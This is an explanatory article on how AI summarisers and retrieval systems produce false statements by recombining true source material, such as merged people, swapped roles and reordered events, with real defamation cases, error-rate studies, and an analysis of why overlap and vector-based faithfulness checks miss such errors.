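The false accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they were back a few days later. Correcting the source wouldn't have helped, because nobody has suggested that Bernklau's articles were wrong.

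The second case involves a shared surname. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. In iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, MacIsaac says he later learned that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised to him.

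The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) likewise attributes the error to a blend of two biographies. It also reports that searching for the musician's name alone no longer produced an AI-generated biography, but that a search combining his name with a town connected to the other man returned a summary with the words "convicted of sexual assault". Such a search would probably retrieve pages about both men, so the result suggests that the summary merged them. This was a single search, though, and that summary later disappeared too.

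Google didn't give a specific cause, but a spokesperson referred to cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The published accounts don't quote the articles about the other man, so readers can't compare the articles with the summary word by word. If those articles contained the offences and the surname, and other retrieved pages identified the musician, Google's system could have produced the false biography without adding any new facts.

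MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac ended the case on 29 July, before a court had tested any of his claims.

National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that by May, searches for the other man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The warning is useful, but news coverage of the mix-up has created many pages that contain MacIsaac's full name alongside the offences. A summary of one of those pages could repeat the accusation just by dropping the word "falsely".

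False accusations in AI Overviews have led to other legal disputes, but not all of the accusations are clearly merges. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a complaint by James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative. He alleges that an overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't say so. His claims remain unproven, and the error could be a merge, an invention or something else.

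In these cases, merges or very similar errors reached the public in widely used products. The cases can't establish how common such errors are, because people report the damaging ones and rarely notice the rest.

### Copied sentences that mislead

Copied text can mislead too, as the summary about Mount Everest did. Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems they found in extractive summaries into five types. Two types concern coreference, which is when different expressions refer to the same thing, as a name and a later "he" often do. Two concern discourse, the way sentences or parts of sentences connect. The examples about Mount Everest all come from summaries of the article on climbers and their trash:

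| Type | Example | Share of the 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | "That's why" the Indian army plans a clean-up now seems to refer to climbers failing to reach the top, when it should refer to their trash | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | A summary opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | Climbers seem to have died to clean up the trash | 1.1% |
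| Incomplete discourse | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | Readers could think that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest | 4.9% |

The shares add up to 36.0%, more than the 30.3% of summaries with any problem, because some summaries had several.

In the first example, the article's sentence about the clean-up follows two sentences about trash. The summariser left those two out, so "that" now refers to the previous sentence it kept. This changed the meaning, even though the wording of the clean-up sentence and the one now before it stayed the same.

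The summaries came from 16 extractive systems, each applied to the same 100 news articles. The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, which keeps them in their original context. The two systems with the most problems chose the sentences or fragments that shared the most words with a human-written summary, so high overlap with such a summary did not prevent problems.

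Most current models write their own sentences, but joining facts can still introduce errors, as it does in sentence fusion. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct merge lists of claims into biographies. Perfect merging would have made the biographies 100% factual, but they were 94.4% and 92.7% factual for claims from two different models. When the researchers examined 20 faulty samples, they traced five to the merging step. The sample and the model were both small, and the researchers concluded that such errors were relatively rare.

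### True events in a false order

Readers usually assume that a story tells events in the order they happened, and that earlier events may have caused later ones. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example about a couple, Mike and Amy. Mike was violent, the couple broke up, and Amy later went on an outing with another man, John. In the false version, the outing comes first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

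The researchers built a test set of such stories, called MontageLie after the film technique of creating a new meaning by rearranging scenes:

1. They took 1,303 summaries, 666 of television episodes and 637 of literary texts, together with the full transcripts or texts.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split each summary into a list of events in chronological order.
3. A program shuffled the events by a chosen amount.
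4. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story from the shuffled list, one event at a time. The prompt told it to treat each event as happening after everything it had already written.
5. The model also reworded the true and false versions using other storytelling techniques, such as flashbacks.

Each item therefore has two true texts and eight false ones. The sources average about 4,200 words and the original summaries about 260.

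To measure how far a list is out of order, the researchers count inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. A list of n events has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the formula is

ShuffleD = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

The result is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. Five events form ten pairs. If only the first two events change places, one pair is wrong and ShuffleD is 0.1. The four levels of difficulty are ranges of this number:

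| Level | ShuffleD | An example with five events | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 of 10 |

A smaller change is harder to spot because most of the story is still in the right order.

### Why isolated facts are not enough

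Five events have 120 possible orders, and the number of true events is the same in all of them. A method like FActScore, which only counts true facts, can't score the right order higher than the others, however well it checks each fact.

Splitting a text into facts also separates the clauses of a sentence. Chiang and Lee illustrate this with the deliberately absurd claim that because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million. Both facts are true, but the word "because" adds a claim that neither contains.

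A program could avoid this weakness by writing the relations down as separate claims, such as "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John" or "the Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 died in 1970". An ordinary check could then reject them. To check the order of events, the program would only need to compare each event with the next one, because if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, the whole list is. Five events would require only four extra checks. Deciding which implied causes and identities to write down would be harder.

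Zheng and colleagues took a different approach, called DoveScore. It separates event facts, such as someone resigning, from descriptive facts, such as octopuses having three hearts. It checks each fact against the source and then has a model sort the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text. The formula is

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

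- S_E is the share of event facts that the source supports.
- S_EO is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two orders.
- S_D is the share of descriptive facts that the source supports.
- α is the share of all facts that are events.

The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini in three ways. As a plain LLM judge, it read the whole text and rated how well it matched the source. It also served as the fact checker for FActScore and as the model behind DoveScore. The figures are ROC AUC, where 50% is guessing:

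| Level | GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | FActScore | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.8% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Medium | 66.4% | 51.1% | 68.3% |
| Hard | 63.2% | 50.2% | 65.8% |
| Extreme | 58.6% | 49.7% | 57.9% |
| Average | 64.2% | 50.5% | 65.3% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as expected from the argument about order. The same model does almost 14 points better when it reads the whole text, so splitting the text discarded information the model could use. The overlap and entailment checks in the study averaged between 51.6% and 56.6%.

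DoveScore has the highest average, but it beats the plain judge by only about one point. On the extreme level it falls behind both that judge and Qwen3-32B, an open model that scored 59.2%.

One possible reason is the formula itself. Suppose a story has five events and five descriptive facts, all true, but the first two events are swapped. Then α is 0.5, S_EO is 0.9, and the DoveScore is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. An otherwise accurate story with one unsupported descriptive fact scores lower, at 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Yet the order of the two swapped events may determine who was to blame. A sorting mistake would also lower a true story's score as much as the swap lowers the false one's, and Zheng and colleagues identify the sorting step as the part that most needs work.

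DoveScore doesn't solve the problem of merged people either. It accepts support from anywhere in the source, so an account that merges the two Dick Hanleys could still pass. D-FActScore tests identity but, unlike DoveScore, doesn't test order.

These results are a poor guide to the best current models, because the researchers didn't test any large proprietary ones. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 58.7%. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 50.9% for the smallest model to 63.5% for the largest, so a much stronger model might well do better.

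The false stories also differ from ordinary summarisation errors because a model was instructed to write them. It reworded the events, so the stories may contain words that aren't in the source, and only some would count as recombination errors. Two annotators, one of them an author of the study, checked 200 of the stories and found that at least 96% at every level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the original events. But people wrote the true summaries, so a check could have relied on the difference in style between human and model writing as well as on the order of events.

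## How often these errors occur

No published study seems to count recombination errors as their own category. Researchers instead count related categories, such as intrinsic errors or conflicts with the source. Each of these includes some errors that aren't recombinations and excludes some that are. The studies also count in different units, which can change the results a lot.

The closest match is the Japanese dataset by Tanaka and colleagues, whose intrinsic errors are nearly the same as recombination errors. In one article, a woman followed a man called Lewis home and called the police, who then questioned him. The summary had the woman question him. Six annotators labelled the sentences of 390 summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models trained on Japanese text:

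| Model | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Paraphrase error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 21 | 30 |
| Swallow | 68 | 17 | 11 |
| LLM-jp | 40 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 151 | 63 | 44 |

Intrinsic errors make up 59% of these labels, or 71% without the paraphrase errors.

The table shows how errors divide into types, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers kept an article only if GPT-4o flagged a suspected error in at least one of the article's three summaries. This screening could also have distorted the division into types. If GPT-4o detects invented facts more easily than swapped roles, for instance, the dataset contains too few swaps.

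A sentence counted as an error only if at least two of the six annotators objected to it. Another 149 sentences each drew only one objection and were not labeled as errors. Tanaka and colleagues set the threshold at two because annotators easily overlook such errors. For the same reason, some of the 149 are probably real errors.

### Early news summaries

Older studies of news summaries are larger. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had crowd workers check 2,250 summaries of 500 articles. Three workers read each sentence, decided whether the article supported it and, if not, chose an error type from a list. Half of the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, where summaries average three sentences, and half from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The workers found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail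 summaries and 92% of those from XSum.

FRANK's types describe which part of a statement is wrong, without regard to where the words came from. The paper illustrates them with a short text about the Ebola vaccine that the FDA approved in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and about work on a COVID-19 vaccine. Applying the word condition to those examples gives a mixed result:

| FRANK's type | Example | Are all the content words in the text? |
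|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The FDA "rejected" the Ebola vaccine | No ("rejected") |
| Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019" | Yes |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | Yes |
| Coreference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | Yes |
| Discourse link | Scientists run "human trials" first and sequence the DNA "of the virus" afterwards | No ("human", "virus") |
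| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | No ("China") |
| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | No ("accepted") |

The most common types were entity and coreference errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries, and out-of-article and entity errors in XSum summaries. Swapped roles count as entity errors, so recombination errors may well have been frequent in both datasets. But an entity error can also involve a name that isn't in the article, and the published types don't separate these two kinds of error.

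All the systems in the study are now obsolete. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of summaries with an error ranged from 74% for a simple early network to 23% for BERTSum, which builds on the pretrained model BERT. The pretrained systems improved mainly by making fewer errors within single statements, so mistakes in pronouns and in the links between statements made up a larger share of their errors.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine datasets of this kind in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. Four of the datasets had detailed error labels, which they converted to a common scheme of intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Extrinsic errors made up about 50% of errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries and about 70% in XSum summaries. The newest systems compared were BART, PEGASUS and T5, which all predate ChatGPT.

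The way XSum was built probably explains part of the difference. Each reference summary is the opening sentence of an article, and the source is the rest of the article. The opening sentence often contains a fact that the rest doesn't repeat, so a system trained on these pairs learns to add facts that aren't in the source. Tanaka and colleagues noticed the same problem in a related dataset and put the openings back into the source articles.

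The 50% and 70% figures are less reliable than they look, because datasets label the same summaries differently. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries labeled consistent with the source in one dataset and inconsistent in another. For 98 of them, the conflicting labels came from FRANK and the dataset that Maynez and colleagues built for their 2020 paper. Those two datasets cover the same XSum summaries, but their mixes of error types look very different.

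Some of the disagreement comes from translating error labels into a common scheme. Tang and colleagues counted all of FRANK's entity errors as extrinsic, although they found on inspection that these could be intrinsic or extrinsic. Swapping two names from the article would therefore count as an extrinsic error. They avoided the problem for XSum by leaving FRANK out of the combined figure, but they kept its labels in the CNN/DailyMail figure, so the true extrinsic share there may be lower than 50%.

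Annotators of a single dataset also struggled to agree on error types. Even when all three of FRANK's annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was only 0.39.

### What RAGTruth labels

RAGTruth covers larger language models and a wider range of tasks. Besides answering questions and summarising news, the models had to describe restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and a few customer reviews. Niu and colleagues collected one response from each of six models for 2,965 inputs:

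| Task | Responses | Share with a marked error | Marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Describing a business | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| Summarising CNN/DailyMail stories | 3,768 | 30.9% | 1,474 |
| Summarising recent news | 1,890 | 27.6% | 598 |
| All tasks | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

All six models date from 2023. The four open models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) wrote 89% of the faulty responses, so the overall rate of 43.1% mostly reflects their errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each made errors in about 14% of their responses. The gap was even wider in question answering, where *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) gives rates of 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

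Annotators gave each marked stretch one of four labels:

- Evident conflict: the response directly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number or a misspelled name.
- Subtle conflict: the response changes the meaning, often by substituting a term with different implications.
- Evident baseless information: the response adds invented details.
- Subtle baseless information: the response adds inferences, opinions or sentiments that nobody can verify from the source.

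Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. However, the distinction between conflict and baseless information does not match the distinction between recombination errors and other errors.

Some conflicts depend on a new word. Yamada and Arase quote a summary in which a pharmacists' association "has urged laws" that would bar pharmacists from taking part in executions. According to the article, the association opposes such laws. The annotators correctly marked a conflict, but it depends on "urged", which isn't in the sentence that the summary misreports.

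Some baseless statements use only words from the source. The business data included fields such as WiFi and outdoor seating, and models often treated an empty field as a "no". If the WiFi field is blank and the response states "no WiFi", the claim is unsupported even though it adds no new content word. This is a recombination error, but Niu and colleagues label it as evident baseless information. They also tag these cases separately, so researchers can find them.

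### Counting characters and counting responses

Yamada and Arase counted the characters in the marked stretches for two of the three tasks:

| Label | Characters in answers to questions | Characters in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 2,349 | 5,812 |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | 339 |
| Evident baseless information | 23,441 | 10,820 |
| Subtle baseless information | 5,545 | 1,020 |
| Conflict as a share of all four | 7.5% | 34.2% |

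By this measure, conflict is a small problem in question answering and a moderate one in summarisation. The picture changes when researchers count responses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* gives counts for three of the models, with 1,959 responses each:

| Model | Responses with any error | With a conflict | With baseless information | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
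| Llama 2 7B | 1,207 | 603 (50%) | 849 (70%) | 245 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,110 | 616 (55%) | 858 (77%) | 364 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,308 | 709 (54%) | 915 (70%) | 316 |

The percentages are shares of the responses that contain an error, and they add up to more than 100% because some responses contain both kinds. About half of each model's faulty responses contain a conflict.

Both measures can be right. Suppose a response about the lawsuit reads "Birch sued Alder. The judge later described the case as a waste of public money." An annotator marks the first sentence as a conflict and the second as baseless. Without the full stops, the conflict is 16 characters long and the baseless sentence 61, so conflict makes up 21% of the marked characters. But a count of responses includes this one once under conflict and once under baseless information.

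Conflicts in RAGTruth tend to take up less of a response than baseless information does. The same paper recounted the responses, including an error only if it covered at least 10% of the response's tokens. For Llama 2 7B, the number of responses with a conflict fell 77%, from 603 to 137, while the number with baseless information fell 60%, from 849 to 338. The other two models showed the same pattern.

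Length explains only part of the gap between the tables, which also cover different data. The character counts leave out the business descriptions, which contain 65% of all the marked stretches in RAGTruth. The response counts include those descriptions but leave out three of the six models. Nobody has published both measures for the same set of responses, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from counting characters rather than responses.

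The percentage of responses with an error is more useful to readers who want to know how often an answer contains a serious mistake. One swapped name can do as much damage as a long invented paragraph. But this percentage depends heavily on length, because a longer response has more chances to go wrong. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained an error, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

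Counting smaller units gives a lower error rate. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) examined 1,350 RAGTruth responses, and 684 of them, about half, contained an error. It also split the responses into concepts (roughly, their distinct content words), and only 7.6% of the concepts fell within a stretch of text marked as an error.

### Newer models

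*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models released in 2024, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. A language model labelled their responses, following instructions that put conflicts and baseless content in a single category.

*HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 statements classed as hallucinations, taken from summaries by the most capable models it tested. The model had misused the source document in 83% of them and brought in an outside fact in the other 17%. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were common, while grammatical errors had almost disappeared.

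This is a much higher share of misuse than Tang and colleagues found in older summaries. It fits the idea that newer models invent less, so a growing share of their remaining errors comes from misreading the source. The Japanese figures also fit this idea. But the studies used different definitions and ways of selecting examples, and misusing a document can still produce an error with a new word in it, such as "rejected" in the Ebola example. The 83% therefore suggests only that recombination errors could be the majority of errors in some modern summaries. It does not measure how many summaries contain one.

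The best-known recent audit of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

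None of these figures measures how often recombination errors occur. The EBU report has separate chapters on accuracy, direct quotes and opinion presented as fact, among others. A swapped role would probably come under accuracy, a quotation given to the wrong speaker under direct quotes, and a missing "according to" under opinion. The accuracy figure also includes outdated information, which an assistant may have copied faithfully from an old article.

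A smaller study kept closer to grounded generation by asking questions about supplied documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers contained a hallucination:

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in each faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 of 15 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 | 3 |

The averages imply about 31 hallucinations in the 12 faulty answers. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated in 40% of their answers, but Gemini made more errors per answer. With so few answers, the differences between the tools could easily be due to chance.

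The most direct evidence for 2026 models covers only individual kinds of error. For example, Zhu and colleagues found a "right number, wrong account" rate of about 5% to 6% for the two strongest models they tested on company filings. No comparable evidence exists for swapped roles or merged people, and the count of reversed facts from clinical notes dates from GPT-4.

### How to get a direct estimate

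Researchers wouldn't need a new dataset to make a first estimate. RAGTruth's annotators have already tested the support condition, and a program could test the word condition:

1. Take every stretch that the annotators marked, and rewrite it as one or more complete claims.
2. Reduce each claim and its source to content words in their dictionary forms.
3. Count the claims whose content words all occur in the source.
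4. Divide by the number of marked claims to get the share of errors that are recombinations. To get a rate per response, count the responses with at least one such claim and divide by all responses.

If U is the set of claims that the annotators marked as unsupported, and S_c is the source for claim c, then the share in step 4 is

|{c ∈ U : V(c) ⊆ V(S_c)}| ÷ |U|

The first step matters because a marked stretch can be longer or shorter than a claim. In the answer about the two employment laws, the annotators marked both statements about company size as one stretch. A program that tested the whole stretch might reject it if "twenty" isn't in the source. It would then miss the claim about the FEHA, which is a recombination error on its own.

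Harmless synonyms and different spellings would lower the estimate, because the program would exclude a claim that contains one even if the error itself uses only the source's words. In the business descriptions, the program would also treat "outdoor" as new unless it split field names such as "OutdoorSeating" into separate words.

Chance matches would raise the estimate, though less than with long reports, because RAGTruth's sources average only 381 words. Comparing each claim only with the relevant passage would further reduce chance matches.

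The researcher would also have to decide whether the user's question is part of the source. Answers often repeat words from the question that don't appear in the retrieved passages, so including the question would let more claims count as built entirely from words in the source.

A hand check can correct for the program's mistakes. The researcher reads a random sample of the claims that passed the word test and another of those that failed it. The corrected share is

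w₁ × a + w₂ × b

- w₁ and w₂ are the shares of marked claims that passed and failed.
- a is the share of the passing sample that a reader accepts as recombination errors.
- b is the share of the failing sample that a reader accepts as recombination errors, for example because the program didn't recognise a field name.

Suppose 30% of claims pass and 70% fail, and readers accept 80% of the sampled passes and 5% of the sampled failures. The corrected share is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, or 27.5%.

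That correction can't recover errors that the annotators never marked. They may miss recombination errors more often than other kinds, because a familiar name in the wrong place stands out less than an unfamiliar name. Dropped words are also hard to annotate, since annotators can only mark words that are in the response. If a summary leaves out "may", the annotator has to notice its absence and then decide which of the remaining words to mark.

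A new study could measure this bias by planting equal numbers of swaps and invented facts and comparing how many of each the annotators find. Pagnoni and colleagues already used artificial errors to monitor their annotators' work. If annotators found 60% of the planted swaps and 90% of the planted inventions, then 60 swaps and 90 inventions marked among the real errors would imply about 100 of each. Counting only the marked errors would give swaps a 40% share instead of about 50%.

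## Checks that compare words and vectors

Overlap checks, the simplest automatic checks, are based on the assumption that a faithful text mostly reuses the source's words. A recombination error also reuses them, so an overlap check can detect one only if it considers more than which words appear, such as their order or context.

### Single words and word pairs

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. N-gram precision is the share of a claim's n-grams that also occur in the source:

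P_n(c, S) = Σ_g min(count of g in c, count of g in S) ÷ Σ_g (count of g in c)

Here g stands for each distinct n-gram in the claim c. The "min" means a claim gets no extra credit for repeating a word more often than the source does.

For single words (unigrams, n = 1), the formula uses only word counts. Reordering a claim leaves the counts unchanged, so it can't change the score. "Birch sued Alder" and "Alder sued Birch" therefore get the same unigram precision against any source. Word pairs (bigrams, n = 2) do reflect order, but only between neighbours. These are the scores for some claims about the invented lawsuit:

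| Claim | Supported? | Single words found | Word pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alder Ltd sued Birch Ltd for $5 million" | Yes | 8/8 | 7/7 |
| "Birch Ltd sued Alder Ltd for $5 million" | No | 8/8 | 6/7 |
| "Alder took Birch to court over $5 million" | Yes | 6/8 | 2/7 |
| "The court did order Birch to pay" | No | 7/7 | 5/6 |
| "Alder Ltd sued Birch Ltd for $5 million in costs" | No | 10/10 | 9/9 |

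Swapping the companies breaks only one pair, "sued Alder". The faithful paraphrase loses five of its seven pairs, so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the swap. The last claim is false but scores perfectly on both measures. The source contains "$5 million" and "million in costs", and the claim joins them at "million".

Longer sequences don't solve the problem. With three-word sequences, the swapped claim falls to 2/6, but the faithful paraphrase falls to 0/6.

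The BLEU and ROUGE families of scores measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. BLEU, developed for machine translation, combines the precision of sequences of one to four words. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and word pairs, respectively, while ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Word order can help a lot when the source is a single sentence. *TRUE* tested several scores on the Wikipedia pairs from PAWS, the dataset of sentences with swapped words. A score based on single words had a ROC AUC of 51.1%, about the same as guessing, because paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs had almost the same word overlap. BLEU reached 77.3% and ROUGE-L 82.2%. Part of this success may come from how the dataset was built, because a score could do well just by distinguishing sentences with swapped words from sentences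 translated into German and back.

The advantage disappears with longer sources. On two sets of BBC summaries in the same study, ROUGE-L scored 47.5% and 52.9%. It did little better on MontageLie's reordered stories.

Adding errors to a summary can even raise its overlap score. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) used a program to insert errors into human-written summaries, then compared the altered summaries with the source articles. Some errors changed names or pronouns, while others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. As the number of negated verbs and reversed adjectives increased in one-sentence BBC summaries, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 10.61 to 10.92 and the average ROUGE-L score from 9.32 to 9.55.

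This is probably because negating "bought" produces "did not buy", and most articles contain "did" and "not" somewhere. ROUGE-2 fell, as it should, but only from 2.56 to 2.52. In summaries of conversations, all three scores fell as errors were added, so the problem depends on the kind of text.

### Word vectors and context

Vector scores are meant to recognise paraphrases. Words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction.

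BERTScore finds the most similar source word for each word in the claim and averages the results. In its precision form, for a claim with m words, the score is

(1 ÷ m) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, s_j)

where x_i is the vector for word i of the claim and s_j is the vector for word j of the source. (In practice, the model may split a word into several tokens.)

BERTScore uses a model that adjusts each word's vector to the surrounding text. "Alder" before "sued" has a slightly different vector from "Alder" after it, so swapping the companies can lower the score. If every word had one fixed vector, the score wouldn't depend on word order, just as unigram precision doesn't. Each word in "Birch sued Alder" would match itself in the source with a similarity of 1, giving a perfect average.

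The two vectors for a swapped name still represent the same name and usually remain similar. If the swapped names each match at 0.94 and "sued" matches at 0.98, the average is about 0.95. A faithful paraphrase could easily score lower. *TRUE* reports a ROC AUC of 77.5% for BERTScore on the PAWS pairs, which is far better than the single-word score but below ROUGE-L, which uses no vectors.

In Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, BERTScore fell as errors accumulated, from 83.76 to 83.26 for the negated verbs and altered adjectives in BBC summaries. They also compared BERTScore with human error labels on 250 real machine-written summaries from each of two datasets. Its correlation with the level of error was −0.17 for news, which is weak but in the right direction, and 0.03 for conversations, which is practically zero.

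Other checks compress a whole passage into one vector, or embedding, and compare it with the vector for the answer. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested such checks using conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds with a guaranteed detection rate. The checks detected 94% of synthetic hallucinations and flagged no faithful answers. In tests with real hallucinations, they flagged 88% of faithful answers in RAGTruth and 100% in another benchmark, HaluEval. These figures cover all kinds of hallucinations, but Sinha's explanation, that a plausible false answer can stay very close in meaning to its source, fits recombination errors well.

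### Twelve checks on minimal pairs

Real summaries differ in length, style and number of errors, so it is hard to tell which difference affects a score. A minimal pair avoids most of these differences because it consists of a text and a copy with one small error. BUMP, the test set that includes the $250 million drug haul example, contains 889 such pairs.

Ma and colleagues started with human-written summaries of 200 CNN and Daily Mail articles and asked crowd workers to add one error at a time. The researchers specified the type of error for the first 100 articles, which produced 693 pairs, and let workers make any error for the other 100, which produced 196.

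The specified errors affected a predicate (what happened), an entity (who or what was involved) or a circumstance (such as when or where). Each could be intrinsic, using information from the article, or extrinsic, using information from elsewhere. Another type was a pronoun or other reference with the wrong antecedent or none.

The BUMP researchers checked every edit and corrected any wrong labels. When a worker tried to make an extrinsic error but chose a word that was in the article, the researchers relabelled the error as intrinsic. BUMP's intrinsic errors are therefore close to recombination errors, although the unedited part of a summary may still contain words that aren't in the article.

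Ma and colleagues scored twelve checks in two ways. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the faithful summary gets the higher score. ROC AUC compares faithful and unfaithful summaries across the whole set, including summaries of different articles. These are the results for the 326 intrinsic and 269 extrinsic errors among the 693 pairs:

| Check | What it uses | Consistency: intrinsic | Consistency: extrinsic | ROC AUC: intrinsic | ROC AUC: extrinsic |
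|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 51.5% | 76.2% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared word pairs | 57.1% | 77.7% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| BERTScore | Word vectors in context | 77.3% | 85.9% | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| BLEURT | A model trained on human ratings | 70.9% | 81.4% | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| BARTScore | The probability a summariser gives the text | 92.3% | 93.3% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| CoCo | The change in probability when relevant source text is removed | 88.7% | 92.6% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
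| DAE | Entailment | 87.4% | 88.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| SummaC | Entailment | 70.3% | 74.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| FactCC | Entailment | 57.7% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.7% | 88.1% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| QuestEval | Questions and answers | 75.8% | 80.7% | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 64.1% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 66.5% |

Every check does worse on intrinsic errors when measured by consistency. The gap is largest for the two word-overlap scores, at 25 points for BLEU and 21 for ROUGE-2, compared with 9 for BERTScore and 1 for BARTScore. The gap is smaller when measured by ROC AUC, and DAE, BARTScore and FactCC do slightly better on intrinsic errors by that measure.

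BLEU scored the faithful summary higher in only 39.7% of pairs where the other summary had an intrinsic predicate error. One reason may be that the original summaries contain their writers' own words, so an edit can bring the wording closer to the article. In one pair, the edit changed "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" to "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". The article does use "pummeled", but to describe storms hitting the central United States.

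BLEU did well on some types of error. It scored the faithful summary higher in 86.7% of pairs with a pronoun or reference error, while SummaC, an entailment check, did so in only 46.9%.

When workers could choose their own errors, all the checks except FactCC again had lower consistency on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones. ROUGE-2 scored the faithful summary higher in 53.6% of pairs with an intrinsic entity error and 69.4% of pairs with an extrinsic one, but these groups contain only 28 and 62 pairs.

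BARTScore has the highest consistency in the table but only a modest ROC AUC. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a check gives these scores to faithful and unfaithful summaries of three articles:

| Article | Faithful summary | Unfaithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The faithful summary wins in every row, so consistency is 100%. But ROC AUC compares each faithful summary with all three unfaithful ones, and the faithful one wins only six of the nine comparisons, or 67%. In general, if n pairs follow this pattern, with larger differences between articles than within pairs, then

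ROC AUC = (n + 1) ÷ 2n

With 693 pairs, a check could rank every pair correctly and still have a ROC AUC of only 50.07%, which would make it almost useless for classifying summaries individually. ROC AUC is the more relevant figure because a user with one AI-written summary has no faithful version to compare it with. BLEU also penalises a text for being shorter than its reference, which here is the full article, so differences in length could easily outweigh a one-word error.

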